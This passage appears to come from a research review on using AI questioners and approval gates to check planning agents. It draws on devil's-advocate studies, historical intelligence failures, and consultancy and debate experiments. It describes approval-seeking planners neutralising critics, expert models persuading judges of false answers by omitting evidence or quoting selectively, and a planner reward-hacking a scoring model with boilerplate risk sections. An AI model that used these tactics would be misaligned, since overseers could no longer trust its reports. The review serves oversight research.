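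In the 1986 experiment, challenged groups were less satisfied than consensus groups. One explanation for the difference from Lee and colleagues' result is that nobody has to resent a colleague when a model raises the objections. But Lee and colleagues did not measure whether the groups made better decisions, and their tasks offered stable, ambitious and compromise options with no correct answer.

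### A critic compared with a list of prompts

Han and Martelaro (2026), in *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration*, had 45 design students improve a city website for reporting problems such as potholes and graffiti. After a first draft, a third of the students reflected on their own work. Another third worked through written prompts about people whose interests might conflict with the design. The rest received two rounds of objections from an AI agent that had seen their draft. The written prompts came from the agent's own instructions, so this study, unlike most of this research, can separate the effect of the agent from the effect of its method.

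| Average per student, unless marked as a total | Reflection alone | Written prompts | AI critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas added | 2.13 | 0.80 | 1.27 |
| Ideas edited | 0.53 | 1.60 | 1.93 |
| Ideas rewritten (total) | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Ideas deleted (total) | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Reconsidered what makes the design effective (1–7) | 4.00 | 5.47 | 5.47 |
| Changed their design thinking (1–7) | 3.60 | 4.13 | 5.33 |

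The written prompts achieved most of what the critic did. Students given either one edited significantly more ideas than students who only reflected. The difference between the prompts and the critic was not significant, but with 15 students in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. This is another reason to test a fixed list of questions against the questioner in *Socrates*.

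The agent's advantage over the written prompts was that its objections were specific. One student had proposed a chatbot that would resolve any question online. The agent objected that some older residents don't use smartphones or computers, and the student changed the chatbot to record the problem and pass the conversation to the city's call centre. By contrast, three students with the written prompts neither added nor revised any ideas, and one of them said it would take a day or two to work out what the conflicts were. Another student with the prompts did add ideas but said it was discouraging to wonder whether people would approve of them, so general questions can discourage a planner without showing it what to fix.

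It is unclear whether the extra editing improved the designs. The students' own ratings of how well they had met the goal did not differ significantly between conditions, and Han and Martelaro did not have outside judges score the designs. Mei and colleagues' coding agents often made edits that left the original problem in place, and the students may have done the same.

The students could also limit what the critic challenged. Before the second round of objections, they could put ideas in a frame marked "Consensus" to show they had made up their minds. Eleven of the 15 used it to protect ideas, including plans to use a chatbot or other AI, from further objections. They believed the benefits outweighed the risks or that they could solve the problems later. This is a sensible way for a designer who is willing to be challenged to save time, but a planner that wants approval could use the same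 control to stop the questioner from challenging the weakest part of its plan.

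## Assigned critics, sincere dissenters and how critics are neutralised

People usually know that a devil's advocate is playing an assigned role, so they can answer every objection politely and change nothing. A question-only agent is in much the same position, since the planner can usually tell that asking questions is the agent's job.

### The same arguments with and without the role

In 2001, Charlan Nemeth, a social psychologist at Berkeley, and her colleagues published two experiments that compared devil's advocates with sincere dissenters who made the same arguments. She describes both experiments in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions*.

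In one experiment, groups of four sat behind partitions and communicated by computer. They had to agree on compensation for an injured person's pain and suffering, choosing from eight bands that rose in steps of $75,000 to "over $525,000". Everyone started below $150,000. The researchers had written all the messages in advance, and each participant saw messages that appeared to come from two colleagues who agreed with them and a third who either agreed too, sincerely argued for a much larger sum, or argued for it because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate.

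The participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter considered both sides evenly and generally had the most thoughts of their own, rather than paraphrases of what they had read. Those who had faced a devil's advocate listed more thoughts supporting their first view than the sincere dissenter group did. Nemeth concludes that they were convincing themselves they had been right all along.

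However, the comparison she gives is with sincere dissent. To show that a devil's advocate makes people more entrenched, she would also need to show that they defended their first view more than people who met no dissent. A list of thoughts also doesn't show whether anyone made a better decision.

In the other experiment, reported in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate. Groups of four discussed a management problem for eight rounds, and the dissenter was an accomplice who typed the same scripted comments every time. Afterwards, participants suggested as many solutions as they could, and the researchers scored their number and quality.

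| Dissenter | Had the experimenter asked her to argue? | What the others knew about her own view | Did participants find more solutions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere dissenter | No | She believed her argument | Yes |
| Advocate, view unknown | Yes | Nothing | No |
| Advocate, opposite view | Yes | She disagreed with her argument | No |
| Advocate, same view | Yes | She believed her argument | No |

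Sincere dissent also led to more creative solutions, on a measure that combined number and quality. The three kinds of advocate did not differ on any measure. This is surprising because the advocate in the last row believed what she was arguing, and everybody knew it. She differed from the sincere dissenter only in that the experimenter had asked her to argue it.

If planning agents react as these participants did, finding a questioner that really doubts the plan won't solve the problem, because it would still have an assigned role. But the experiment could have missed a moderate difference between advocates, so not finding one is weaker evidence than the finding that sincere dissent had an advantage. The scripts also stopped the advocates from following up on a poor answer, which is the main thing a questioner can do that a written critique can't.

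### Why people discount an assigned critic

Nemeth thinks people don't argue in earnest with someone who is playing a part, because they have no hope of changing that person's mind. She tells Schlitz in *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making* that people are jolted by learning that someone believes something different, not by the information in the argument.

*Creating contrarian teams*, a book extract in Business Standard, puts more of the blame on the critic. It argues that an assigned critic often gives in to the consensus because they have little to gain by pressing hard. That is plausible in real meetings, but it can't explain Nemeth's results, because her scripts fixed how hard each dissenter pressed.

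There is also a reason to discount an assigned critic that has nothing to do with acting or effort. How much an objection should worry the listener depends on how often the critic objects to plans that are sound:

odds of a fault after an objection = odds before × P(objection | fault) / P(objection | no fault)

Suppose 50 plans in 1,000 have a serious fault. A selective critic objects to 40 of those 50, and to 95 of the 950 sound plans. Its objection raises the chance of a fault from 5% to about 30%, since 40 of its 135 objections are to faulty plans. When a critic is assigned to object to every plan, the chance of a fault stays at 5% after it objects, so only the content of its objection can be evidence. These numbers are illustrative, but the reasoning applies to any listener, human or not.

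It applies to *Socrates*, where the questioner reviews every experiment. A planner that understands this has less reason to look for a fault just because it is questioned. It also has less reason to abandon a sound plan, which is the harm "Are you sure?" causes. Knowing the questioner's role could therefore lower both r, the chance that the planner repairs a fault, and d, the chance that it spoils a sound plan, in the earlier formula.

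This reasoning doesn't fully explain Nemeth's results either. A colleague's sincere disagreement is evidence, and the participants who faced the advocate in the table's last row knew that the advocate sincerely disagreed. They should therefore have responded much as participants responded to the sincere dissenter.

### Confidence as the mechanism

Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, studied 201 employees and managers in groups of three. In some groups everyone favoured the same option, while others had a majority and a minority. Some groups of each kind also used devil's advocacy. The researchers measured whether each group mainly sought information that supported the option it already favoured. Real disagreement prevented this bias more effectively than devil's advocacy did.

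They identified confidence as an important mediator, meaning it seems to carry part of the effect. On this account, a colleague's real disagreement makes people less sure of their choice, so they look for evidence on both sides. A devil's advocate doesn't make them less sure, because they already know why that person is disagreeing.

The account is reasonable, but the evidence for it is limited because the researchers controlled who was in each group, not how confident anyone was. Someone who hears a good argument for another option may become less confident and also want to read more about that option, without the first causing the second. A stronger test would lower confidence without adding disagreement, for example by telling some groups that most people get the problem wrong.

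Besides being sincere, the real dissenters in this comparison have already thought of reasons for their view, whereas an advocate in a group that agrees has to invent reasons against an option he or she prefers. Nemeth's scripts removed this advantage and sincere dissent still did better, so better arguments can't be the whole explanation. But her results also fit poorly with the confidence account. If people lose confidence when they learn that a colleague disagrees, an advocate who openly believes her own argument should have helped.

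### When the role adds to real disagreement

Devil's advocacy may work best in groups whose members already disagree. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, studied escalation of commitment, the tendency to persist with a losing course of action or put more into it. They asked people how they would divide money between two alternatives, then used the answers to form groups of three that agreed or disagreed. In some groups, they assigned one member to play devil's advocate. Over a series of decisions, escalation fell in the groups that had both real disagreement and an advocate.

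If sincerity were all that mattered, the assigned role should have added nothing. Perhaps it gave a minority member permission to keep arguing, or made the others hear the minority's case again. Less escalation is not always better, because further investment in a project can be justified after a loss. Greitemeyer and colleagues also discuss whether the groups' behaviour was rational.

A developer could imitate this combination by having the planner write several independent drafts. Where the drafts differ, the questioner can ask about a real disagreement, for example why one draft keeps the old server for a week while another deletes it that night. Nobody seems to have tested this.

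### The case for an assigned critic

These experiments show that sincere dissent is better than assigned dissent, but assigned dissent can still be useful. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) cite Schwenk's meta-analysis as evidence that an assigned critic improves people's judgements. Nemeth measured how widely people thought and how many solutions they found. A reviewer of a database move only needs to raise one objection about the backup, sincere or not, and doesn't need to make the planner more creative.

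Sincere dissent is also unavailable when everyone agrees. In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues had 135 three-person groups choose among four job candidates in a hidden profile task. When all three members initially preferred the same inferior candidate, the group hardly ever chose the best one. Such a group has no sincere dissenter, so in practice it must choose between an assigned critic and no critic.

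Nemeth suggests that such groups write a case against their decision. She told Schlitz about an investment firm, Finchwood Capital, whose staff choose a stock, spend several days writing pages on why the choice is wrong, and then defend this memo under questioning. She calls the practice about as close to sincere dissent as a group without a dissenter can get, but gives no results for it. A planning agent could easily write such a memo before the questioning starts, but it could also easily fill the memo with weak objections to get its plan approved.

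### Doubters with a regular hearing

The people who listen to a critic can neutralise even a sincere one. James Thomson worked on East Asia at the US State Department and the White House from 1961 to 1966. In his *Atlantic* article *How Could Vietnam Happen?*, Thomson (1968) describes what he calls the domestication of dissenters. Officials who doubted the war wanted to remain insiders, and their colleagues wanted a clear conscience. Giving the doubters a regular hearing satisfied both.

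Thomson's main example is George Ball, the under secretary of state, whose colleagues encouraged him to become the in-house devil's advocate on Vietnam. When they considered a further step in the war, they asked him to speak. Thomson supposes that everyone felt good afterwards, Ball because he had fought for what was right and his colleagues because they had listened, but the escalation continued. President Lyndon Johnson is said to have greeted another doubter, his aide Bill Moyers, as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing".

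This is placation, and the hearing itself is the token change. Thomson also describes something closer to capture, which he calls the "effectiveness" trap. Officials kept quiet on one issue so that they would still have influence on the next. Some doubters ended up defending the policy because their superiors thought they would be good at calming its critics. Thomson had to prepare a White House pamphlet called *Why Vietnam* and fought unsuccessfully to add a question mark to the title.

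Ball's own account is less bleak. In *Interview I*, an oral history for Johnson's presidential library, Ball (1971) says that in the autumn of 1964 he dictated, at home at night, a memorandum of about 75 pages that challenged every assumption of the policy. After reading it early the next year, Johnson began holding meetings on Ball's objections. Ball then wrote every few weeks against particular proposals, and Johnson would challenge him on specific pages without looking at the text. ADST, an archive of American diplomats' recollections, quotes Ball's memorandum of 1 July 1965, in which he told Johnson that nobody could assure him of victory, however many troops he sent.

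Johnson did call him "my devil's advocate". Ball accepted the phrase but says he meant every word. He thinks that after a newspaper columnist learned of his first memorandum, the White House deliberately spread the idea that he was only presenting the other side's case. If he is right, the label put a sincere dissenter in a position like that of Nemeth's advocate who believed her own argument.

Both men took part in these events, and Ball had a reason to present himself as effective. They agree that the war escalated anyway, and Thomson concedes that it might have escalated faster without Ball. Neither account shows that Johnson overruled Ball because of the label. Johnson may instead have found the military and political pressures stronger than Ball's arguments.

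According to Ball, Johnson sided with him on two or three occasions and rejected a proposal, but the government adopted it anyway a couple of weeks later. A planner can similarly remove a risky step under questioning and put it back in a later plan. The questioner in *Socrates* keeps its discussions from earlier sessions, so it has a chance of noticing that the step has returned.

Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, would answer Ball's objections by asking what Ball proposed to do instead. Ball's answer was to cut American losses and leave, which nobody would accept. A questioner that may not propose solutions has no answer to give. Developers should therefore tell both agents that a fault in the plan counts even when nobody has offered an alternative.

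### The devil's advocate office in Israeli military intelligence

Israel made the role permanent after Egypt and Syria surprised it with an attack in October 1973. Its military intelligence had concluded that Egypt would not start a war without the air defences to retake most of Sinai. Bar (2024), a former senior Israeli intelligence officer, writes in *7 October* that people partly blamed the failure on military intelligence's dominance over other agencies. The remedies included new analysis departments outside military intelligence and an office within it to challenge its prevailing assessments. *One Year Later, Lessons from Israel's October 7 Intelligence Failures*, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, traces the office to the Agranat Commission, which investigated the 1973 failure. The office's name, *Ipcha Mistabra*, means roughly "the opposite is true". Marchio (2023) writes in *Analytical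 Tradecraft* that American agencies tried to create a devil's advocacy programme after the same war.

On 7 October 2023, Hamas attacked southern Israel and killed at least 1,195 people. The prevailing Israeli assessment had been that Hamas was deterred and wanted quiet. According to The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*, the unit's head challenged that assessment four times in the three weeks before the attack. He wrote notes on 21 and 26 September and repeated his argument at an annual intelligence meeting on the 26th and a weekly debate on the 27th. He argued that Hamas would soon start a confrontation because Israel was moving towards normal relations with Saudi Arabia and the rival Palestinian Authority showed signs of recovery.

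This account comes from an Israeli television report that quotes a letter the officer wrote on 3 December, after the attack. He says that both notes went to all military and political decision-makers, a claim many people could contradict if it were false. According to The Cipher Brief, senior officials ignored the notes, but they may have read them and disagreed. As quoted, the warning gave no date, place or method. Michel Wyss, in CTC Sentinel (2024), a journal published at West Point, distinguishes broad warnings like this one from precise warnings, from which commanders can learn what to prepare for.

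The office had also lost influence by then. Bar writes that it had fewer officers than before and a commander of lower rank, and The Cipher Brief puts its staff at only a handful. Wyss suggests that such offices generally decline because a devil's advocate will presumably be wrong most of the time, so the role becomes routine. The critic who objects to all 1,000 plans is an example of this.

A critic's record can look even worse than it is. Wyss cites reports that Hamas had planned to attack months earlier, on the eve of Passover, but called it off after noticing that Israeli forces had changed position. The army then treated the warning as a false alarm. Questions about plans can have the same problem. If the planner moves the backup after a question, nobody sees the loss that the question prevented.

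The office's job was to disagree, but that may not be why officials dismissed it, because they also dismissed a sincere dissenter with better evidence. A non-commissioned officer in Israel's signals intelligence unit warned in July that a Hamas exercise closely followed a captured plan for invading Israel. IDA, an American defence research institute, quotes a later email in which she says that the plan no longer exists only on paper. It also quotes a lieutenant colonel's response to her warnings: "It sounds imaginary to me." Some reports attribute the dismissal of her warnings to her junior rank and her sex. According to Bar, an analyst, apparently the same one, repeatedly asked for a discussion of the plan. On 28 September her superiors agreed to hold one after the holidays, but Hamas attacked before it took place.

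The case is some evidence that people can give a critic a hearing, or promise one, instead of checking whether the warning is true, but it is poor evidence that they ignore a warning because the critic was assigned the role.

### What could happen between a questioner and a planner

Much of Thomson's account depends on human motives. Ball's colleagues had consciences to ease, and officials had careers and friendships to protect. An agent that a developer starts for one task has none of these in the ordinary sense. Training may still produce a questioner that avoids conflict or a planner that seeks approval, but that would be a different cause, and researchers would have to look for it separately.

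Defending a first view may depend less on pride than it seems to, since Huang and Zhang's model also held on to wrong answers more firmly when it had a written derivation for them. The junior analyst's difficulty may also have a counterpart among AI agents. Some of Shapira and colleagues' models gave more weight to a trustworthy source than to a user, so a planner might give less weight to a question if the planner's instructions describe the agent asking it as a routine reviewer.

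Critics can also be neutralised in ways that don't depend on human motives. If a questioner queries every plan, the fact that it asks gives the planner no information. A system that records only whether the planner answered each question will count hearing the critic as a success, as Ball's colleagues did. The people running the system may also cut back the questioner, as the Israeli army did, because most of its questions change nothing.

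Researchers could easily test whether a planning agent discounts a questioner because of its role. They could send a planner the same questions about the same plans and change only the description of who is asking: a reviewer that questions every plan, a reviewer that questions only plans it doubts, or an engineer who thinks this plan will fail. They would count how many faulty plans the planner repaired and how many sound ones it spoiled. If the reviewer that questions every plan led to fewer repairs, the planner would be discounting it much as Nemeth's participants seem to have discounted her devil's advocates. If it also led to fewer spoiled plans, the developer would have to decide whether missed repairs or spoiled plans do more harm.

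## Questioning an expert who may be defending the wrong answer

The people questioned in the last two groups of experiments mostly had no reason to mislead, but a planner seeking approval does. Since 2023, researchers have studied a similar situation in a test called consultancy. A judge questions an expert who knows more about the subject, then chooses between two answers. The researchers tell the expert which answer to defend, which is the wrong one half the time, and count how often the judge chooses correctly.

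Consultancy comes closest to testing capture directly, because the expert's whole task is to persuade the judge. The test is still imperfect, because a captured questioner has stopped testing the plan, whereas these judges had good reason to keep testing the expert and often failed anyway.

### One session

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester et al., 2026), 80 people questioned Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, about little-known developments in science and technology. One question concerned American policy on supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s. The true answer was that the United States held back an existing market by banning such flights, and the false answer was that it funded exploratory research and then dropped the idea as unworkable.

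The judge picks a statement and gives a confidence from 0 to 100. Suppose the expert has to defend the false statement. It makes its case in at most 100 words, the judge asks a question, and they continue until the expert has had three turns. The judge then picks a statement again and gives a new confidence.

The expert's instructions make winning its main objective and forbid it to concede. In this session, they also forbid any argument that assumes reliable supersonic aircraft exist. When the researchers held a debate on the same question, with a second expert defending the true statement, the expert on the false side argued that nobody can ban something that doesn't exist. Its opponent mentioned Concorde, which began carrying passengers in 1976. Consultancy has no opponent to mention Concorde, so a judge who has never heard of it would have to think to ask whether any airline flew supersonic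 planes at the time, and the expert would have to avoid saying yes.

### Experts with a text the judge can't read

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) devised consultancy to compare with debate. The judges answered questions about science-fiction stories that only the experts could read, and decided when to stop questioning them. Most of the experts were students on a university debating team.

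Judges who questioned one human expert chose correctly 74% of the time, compared with 84% when two experts argued against each other. Since nearly all judges started out close to 50:50, questioning helped them considerably. But experts defending the wrong answer still fooled them 40% of the time.

The judges were also confident when they made those mistakes. Michael and colleagues scored each judge by the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave to the right answer, minus 0.05 for every extra round. A judge who says 50% and stops immediately scores −1, while one who ends up 95% sure of the wrong answer scores below −4. Judges who questioned a human expert averaged −1.24. Most of the shortfall from −1 comes from the penalty for extra rounds, but without it they would still have scored about the same as if they had asked nothing.

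The researchers read through the mistakes and found that in 52% of them (about 13 of 25), the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest expert. That is a small sample, but a larger study found the same problem. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 Turbo as the expert and collected 953 judgements from 21 people. The judges were wrong in 22% of consultancies and 12% of debates. In 74% of the consultancy mistakes, the judge failed to extract key evidence, and in another 14%, the judge went along with the expert although it had offered no plausible evidence.

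Better questions might have helped, since Michael and colleagues describe cases in which careful questioning brought out the right evidence. But in some of Khan and colleagues' sessions, a model asked the questions and a person only read the transcript before deciding. They found no significant difference between those sessions and those in which people asked their own questions. A developer could therefore have one agent question the planner and another decide from the transcript alone, apparently without losing much accuracy.

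An expert is more dangerous when its arguments are selected for persuasiveness. Khan and colleagues had their experts write up to 32 versions of each argument and had another model pick the most convincing. With more versions to choose from, experts improved more at defending wrong answers than right ones, and the model judging them became less accurate. The researchers suggest that models trained to be honest start out good at defending the truth and poor at defending falsehoods, so they have more room to improve at the latter. Michael and colleagues' results fit this explanation. With GPT-4 as the expert, judges were more accurate when it defended the wrong answer (87%) than the right one (74%), perhaps because it was bad at lying.

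This matters for any developer who trains a planner by rewarding it for winning approval. Picking the most persuasive of 32 arguments is a mild version of that training. A questioner that catches a planner's clumsy lies now may not catch the same planner after it has been rewarded for getting past questioners.

### Real quotations that mislead

The judges in both studies had one protection that the questioner in *Socrates* lacks. Experts could quote from the story, and a program marked each quotation that exactly matched the text as verified for the judge to see. In Khan and colleagues' version, quotations that did not match appeared as unverified, and judges were instructed to trust only the verified ones.

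A judge who can't read the story therefore knows that certain words are in it. This deals with one of the worst problems for a question-only check, a planner that quotes a line of code that isn't in the file, because the program opens the file for the questioner.

The quotations mattered a great deal. When Khan and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge and no quotations, its accuracy fell because experts defending the wrong answer could lie more easily. The judge did much better when the experts could only quote than when they could also argue. Their arguments did more harm than good, which is a reason to hide a planner's explanations from the agent that judges the planner, as Anthropic's approval gate does. Verifying quotations isn't foolproof, however, since models acting as judges sometimes believed quotations marked as unverified.

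A program can check that a quotation is real, but not that it is representative. Dishonest experts quoted passages that seemed to support their answer and left out the ones that refuted it. Khan and colleagues point out that a judge who asks for contrary evidence and gets none can't tell whether the expert is hiding it or none exists. In the database example, the planner could quote a real log line saying the backup succeeded and leave out the configuration line that puts backup-01 on the old server.

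But plans have an advantage over stories, because a questioner can often ask for a line that must exist. For example, the configuration must include a line giving the location of backup-01. If the questioner asks the planner to quote that line and the planner quotes something else, that is a strong sign of trouble. The judge of a story can seldom do this, because the author may never have stated the fact in question. Nobody seems to have tested verified quotations in a question-only check of plans, although the program to verify them is simple to write.

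Even good quotations are a poor substitute for reading the source. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) included three tasks in which the expert had an article that the judge could not see. All four judge models did best when they could read the article themselves with no expert involved.

### An expert with nothing to quote

Carro and colleagues' judges had no verified quotations, because the questions were about the real world and there was no hidden text to check the expert's words against. Most of the 507 participants read debates. The 80 who questioned a single expert were 51.25% accurate before the session and 48.75% accurate after it.

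Of the 80 judges, 34 changed their minds, 18 from right to wrong and 16 from wrong to right. The small net drop, from 41 right answers to 39, therefore doesn't mean they ignored the expert. The judges' average confidence also rose from 57 to 73.

The increase in confidence is the more worrying result, because a developer who can't check the questioner's decisions may be tempted to rely on its confidence. Among people who had read debates, confidence was a useful guide to accuracy: those who reported confidence of at least 75 out of 100 were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for all debate judges in the same analysis. In consultancy, confidence rose without any gain in accuracy.

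A sample of 80 is small, and the result is compatible with a true gain of about ten points. Still, the result is much worse than those of the two earlier studies. In one, questioning a single expert raised people's accuracy from about 50% to 74%. In the other, people who questioned an expert got 78%, compared with 60% for people who saw only the question and the two answers. The missing quotations are a likely reason, given what happened when Khan and colleagues removed them. But Carro and colleagues also used a much stronger expert and different questions, and allowed only short answers, so we can't tell from their experiment how much each change mattered.

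### Judges that begin with a belief

Before each session, Carro and colleagues asked judges a more general question, such as whether anyone had developed supersonic aircraft, which separated those with a true general belief from those with a false one. Consultancy didn't improve accuracy in either group. The 48 judges with a true belief went from 29 right answers to 28, and the 32 with a false belief went from 12 to 11.

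The researchers also used Claude Sonnet 4, an older and weaker model than the expert, as the judge. When Sonnet had no assigned belief, its accuracy fell from 84.38% before it questioned the expert to 76.56% afterward. In other sessions, they told Sonnet to adopt either the true general belief or the false one. The table shows how often judges gave up right answers and corrected wrong ones, with counts calculated from the published percentages.

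| Judge | Test | Right answers lost | Wrong answers corrected | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Consultancy | 18 of 41 (44%) | 16 of 39 (41%) | 51% | 49% |
| People | Debate | 4 of 38 (11%) | 19 of 54 (35%) | 41% | 58% |
| Sonnet 4, no assigned belief | Consultancy | 22 of 162 (14%) | 7 of 30 (23%) | 84% | 77% |
| Sonnet 4, no assigned belief | Debate | 17 of 162 (10%) | 5 of 28 (18%) | 85% | 79% |
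| Sonnet 4, true belief | Consultancy | 41 of 184 (22%) | 7 of 16 (44%) | 92% | 75% |
| Sonnet 4, true belief | Debate | 8 of 181 (4%) | 12 of 17 (71%) | 91% | 93% |
| Sonnet 4, false belief | Consultancy | 16 of 22 (73%) | 36 of 178 (20%) | 11% | 21% |
| Sonnet 4, false belief | Debate | 23 of 26 (88%) | 13 of 172 (8%) | 13% | 8% |

People who questioned a single expert gave up right answers about as readily as wrong ones. Sonnet did much the same with answers that matched its assigned belief, dropping 22% of them when the belief was true and 20% when it was false. An expert that is equally persuasive on either side, and wrong half the time, pulls every judge's accuracy towards 50%. This helps a judge that started out mostly wrong and harms one that started out mostly right. Sonnet's average accuracy over both beliefs only moved from 51.5% to 48% because two large changes in opposite directions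 mostly cancelled out.

A questioner with notes on past failures is like the judge with a true belief. It starts with a well-founded suspicion, and a persuasive planner may talk it out of it. A developer could record the questioner's opinion of the plan before and after the discussion, and look closely at plans where its doubts disappeared without new evidence.

The assigned beliefs are a weak imitation of real ones. Sonnet had instructions to answer from its assigned perspective and ignore its general knowledge, but also to change its mind if the arguments were strong enough. Some of its changes of mind may reflect how it resolved those conflicting instructions.

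People did clearly better with debate than with consultancy, correcting far more answers than they changed from right to wrong. The comparison slightly overstates debate's advantage because the debate group started with more wrong answers to correct, and the nine-point gap in final accuracy could be due to chance. Results for models were mixed. Without an assigned belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90% after reading debates, while Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%. The order of the arguments also easily swayed small models. Llama 3.1 8B chose correctly 83% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 42% when it came second.

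### Panels of judges

Several questioners might be harder to persuade than one. Carro and colleagues tested panels of judges, though only after debates, and found that discussion among the judges can make the results worse.

Each panel had three copies of Sonnet as judges, two assigned one belief and the third assigned the other. The judges read a debate and then discussed it. The outnumbered judge changed its answer 25% of the time, compared with 8% for judges in the majority. When the panel had to reach agreement, these figures were 54% and 5%. Outnumbered judges gave way somewhat more often when they were right than when they were wrong, but that difference could be due to chance.

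In panels that had to agree, accuracy fell from 49% before the discussion to 44% after it. The researchers counted the 4% of panels that failed to agree as wrong, which could explain most of the drop. But the pressure to conform is clear from the individual changes. This is a problem for a developer who has copies of one questioner discuss a plan, because if the planner wins over two of three copies, the third is likely to follow.

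Discussion did raise accuracy, from 58% to 64%, in panels of seven judges that ran on a mixture of models and had different assigned personalities. The experiment doesn't show whether the models or the personalities caused the gain. Among people, discussion left accuracy at about 62% to 63% but raised average confidence from 66 to 71.

Counting votes without discussion is safer. Carro and colleagues grouped judges in threes after each had read the same debate alone. The majority was right 62.5% of the time, or 65.3% when more confident judges' votes counted for more. Individual judges were right about 61% of the time, so voting helped only a little.

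The only evidence on panels in consultancy comes from Khan and colleagues. Combining several people's decisions raised accuracy by up to 10 points, with gains in every version of the test, including consultancy. Combining repeated votes from GPT-4 Turbo improved its accuracy after debates but slightly reduced it after consultancies. A plausible explanation is that people notice different things, whereas copies of one model are misled by the same omission.

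### From choosing an answer to approving a plan

A judge in consultancy never improves anything, so a poor result there is not evidence against using a questioner like the one in *Socrates* when the planner's goal is to find its own mistakes.

The experiments do bear on approval gates, because choosing the expert's answer is much like approving its plan. Let h be the chance that the judge sides with an expert who is right, and f the chance that the judge sides with one who is wrong. Since the expert is wrong half the time,

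accuracy = ½·h + ½·(1 − f), so h − f = 2 × accuracy − 1

The difference h − f measures how much approval depends on whether the expert is right. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, it was about 0.48, with f at 0.40 and h at about 0.88. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, it was about zero, assuming the expert was right in half of the 80 sessions.

Suppose 80 of 100 plans are sound. At the 2023 rates, the questioner approves about 70 of the sound plans and 8 of the 20 faulty ones. This raises the share of sound plans among those that go ahead from 80% to 90%, but it also rejects about 10 sound plans. If the questioner approved sound and faulty plans at the same rate (h = f), the share would stay at 80% and the gate would only cause delay. These rates won't carry over exactly to plans.

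Unlike a questioner, the judges also knew that one of two answers was right, so they knew what to look for, and they knew that the expert might be defending the wrong one. A questioner sees only one plan, usually from a planner that has been right many times before. It helps the questioner that a plan to move a database contains many facts that a program could check, and that the planner can be made to run those checks.

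A more serious objection is that researchers ordered the expert to argue for the wrong answer, which real planners rarely have to do. Kenton and colleagues partly answer this with open consultancy, in which the expert defends the answer it would have chosen itself. The expert was right on 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the type of task. It convinced judges about equally often whether it was right or wrong, so they were very accurate when it was right and did badly when it was wrong. Judges accepted wrong answers more often when the expert had chosen them than when they had been assigned. The researchers suggest this is because an expert tends to be wrong on the harder questions.

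So an honest planner can also get a faulty plan approved. It will defend its mistake as convincingly as a dishonest planner would, and the questioner is most likely to miss the mistakes that the planner also found hard to see. But Kenton and colleagues drew this result from existing sessions in which the assigned answer happened to match the expert's own, so the expert still had instructions to persuade. Their result covers sincere mistakes, not a planner that decides on its own to hide a fault.

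The failure to extract evidence is the finding that carries over best to planners. It was the most common cause of mistakes in both studies that looked for causes, with human experts and with a model. It depends only on the expert controlling what the judge sees, and a planner has the same control. Two remedies are to add an opponent who can reveal what the planner leaves out, and to design questions that a dishonest planner can't answer consistently.

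No one has yet tested whether a questioner gradually comes to side with the planner. The closest evidence is that Khan and colleagues' model judges became less willing to believe the expert, right or wrong, over sessions of up to six rounds, while Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between one round and three. This suggests that a long discussion doesn't by itself make a questioner more likely to give in. But six rounds on one question is very different from reviewing the same planner's work for months. A direct test would have to keep one questioner with one planner over many plans, introduce a known fault from time to time, and record whether the questioner still asks about it.

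## Adding an opponent who knows as much as the planner

Judges in consultancy went wrong mostly because the expert controlled what they saw. One remedy is to add a critic that knows as much as the planner and gains by exposing its mistakes. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed this in *AI safety via debate* as a way to train models. Two agents take turns making short statements, a person decides which gave the most true and useful information, and training rewards the winner and penalizes the loser.

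The remedy partly works. In the most thorough experiment so far, training against a critic largely kept a model from learning to fool its judge. But the critic itself learned to fool the judge, and the researchers had to limit how much it could write.

### Reward hacking

A model trained to win a judge's approval can learn to exploit the judge's errors instead of doing the task better, which researchers call reward hacking. Suppose a developer trains the database planner by having another model score its plans, and the scoring model tends to favour plans with a section on risks. The planner learns to include that section in every plan, even when it hasn't looked for risks. Its scores go up, but the backups are no safer. A planner can placate a questioner once without any training, but training makes it repeat whatever won approval.

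A developer must know which answers are right to measure reward hacking. In this made-up example, a judge reviews 100 answers early in training and another 100 later.

| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that are right | 70 | 65 |
| Right answers accepted | 65 of 70 | 64 of 65 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 5 of 30 | 31 of 35 |
| Share accepted (the reward) | 70% | 95% |
| Judge's correlation with the truth | 0.76 | 0.22 |

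The last row is the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC. It is 1 if the judge is always right and 0 if its decisions have nothing to do with whether the answers are right. If TP and FP are the numbers of right and wrong answers the judge accepts, and TN and FN are the numbers of wrong and right answers it rejects, then

MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

A developer who saw only the reward would think this training was going very well.

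### One model trained to solve and to criticise

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. (Kenton also led the 2024 study of open consultancy.) In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model learns from another model's scores. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which the researchers never updated. They knew the right answers, but in the main comparison they used them only for measurement.

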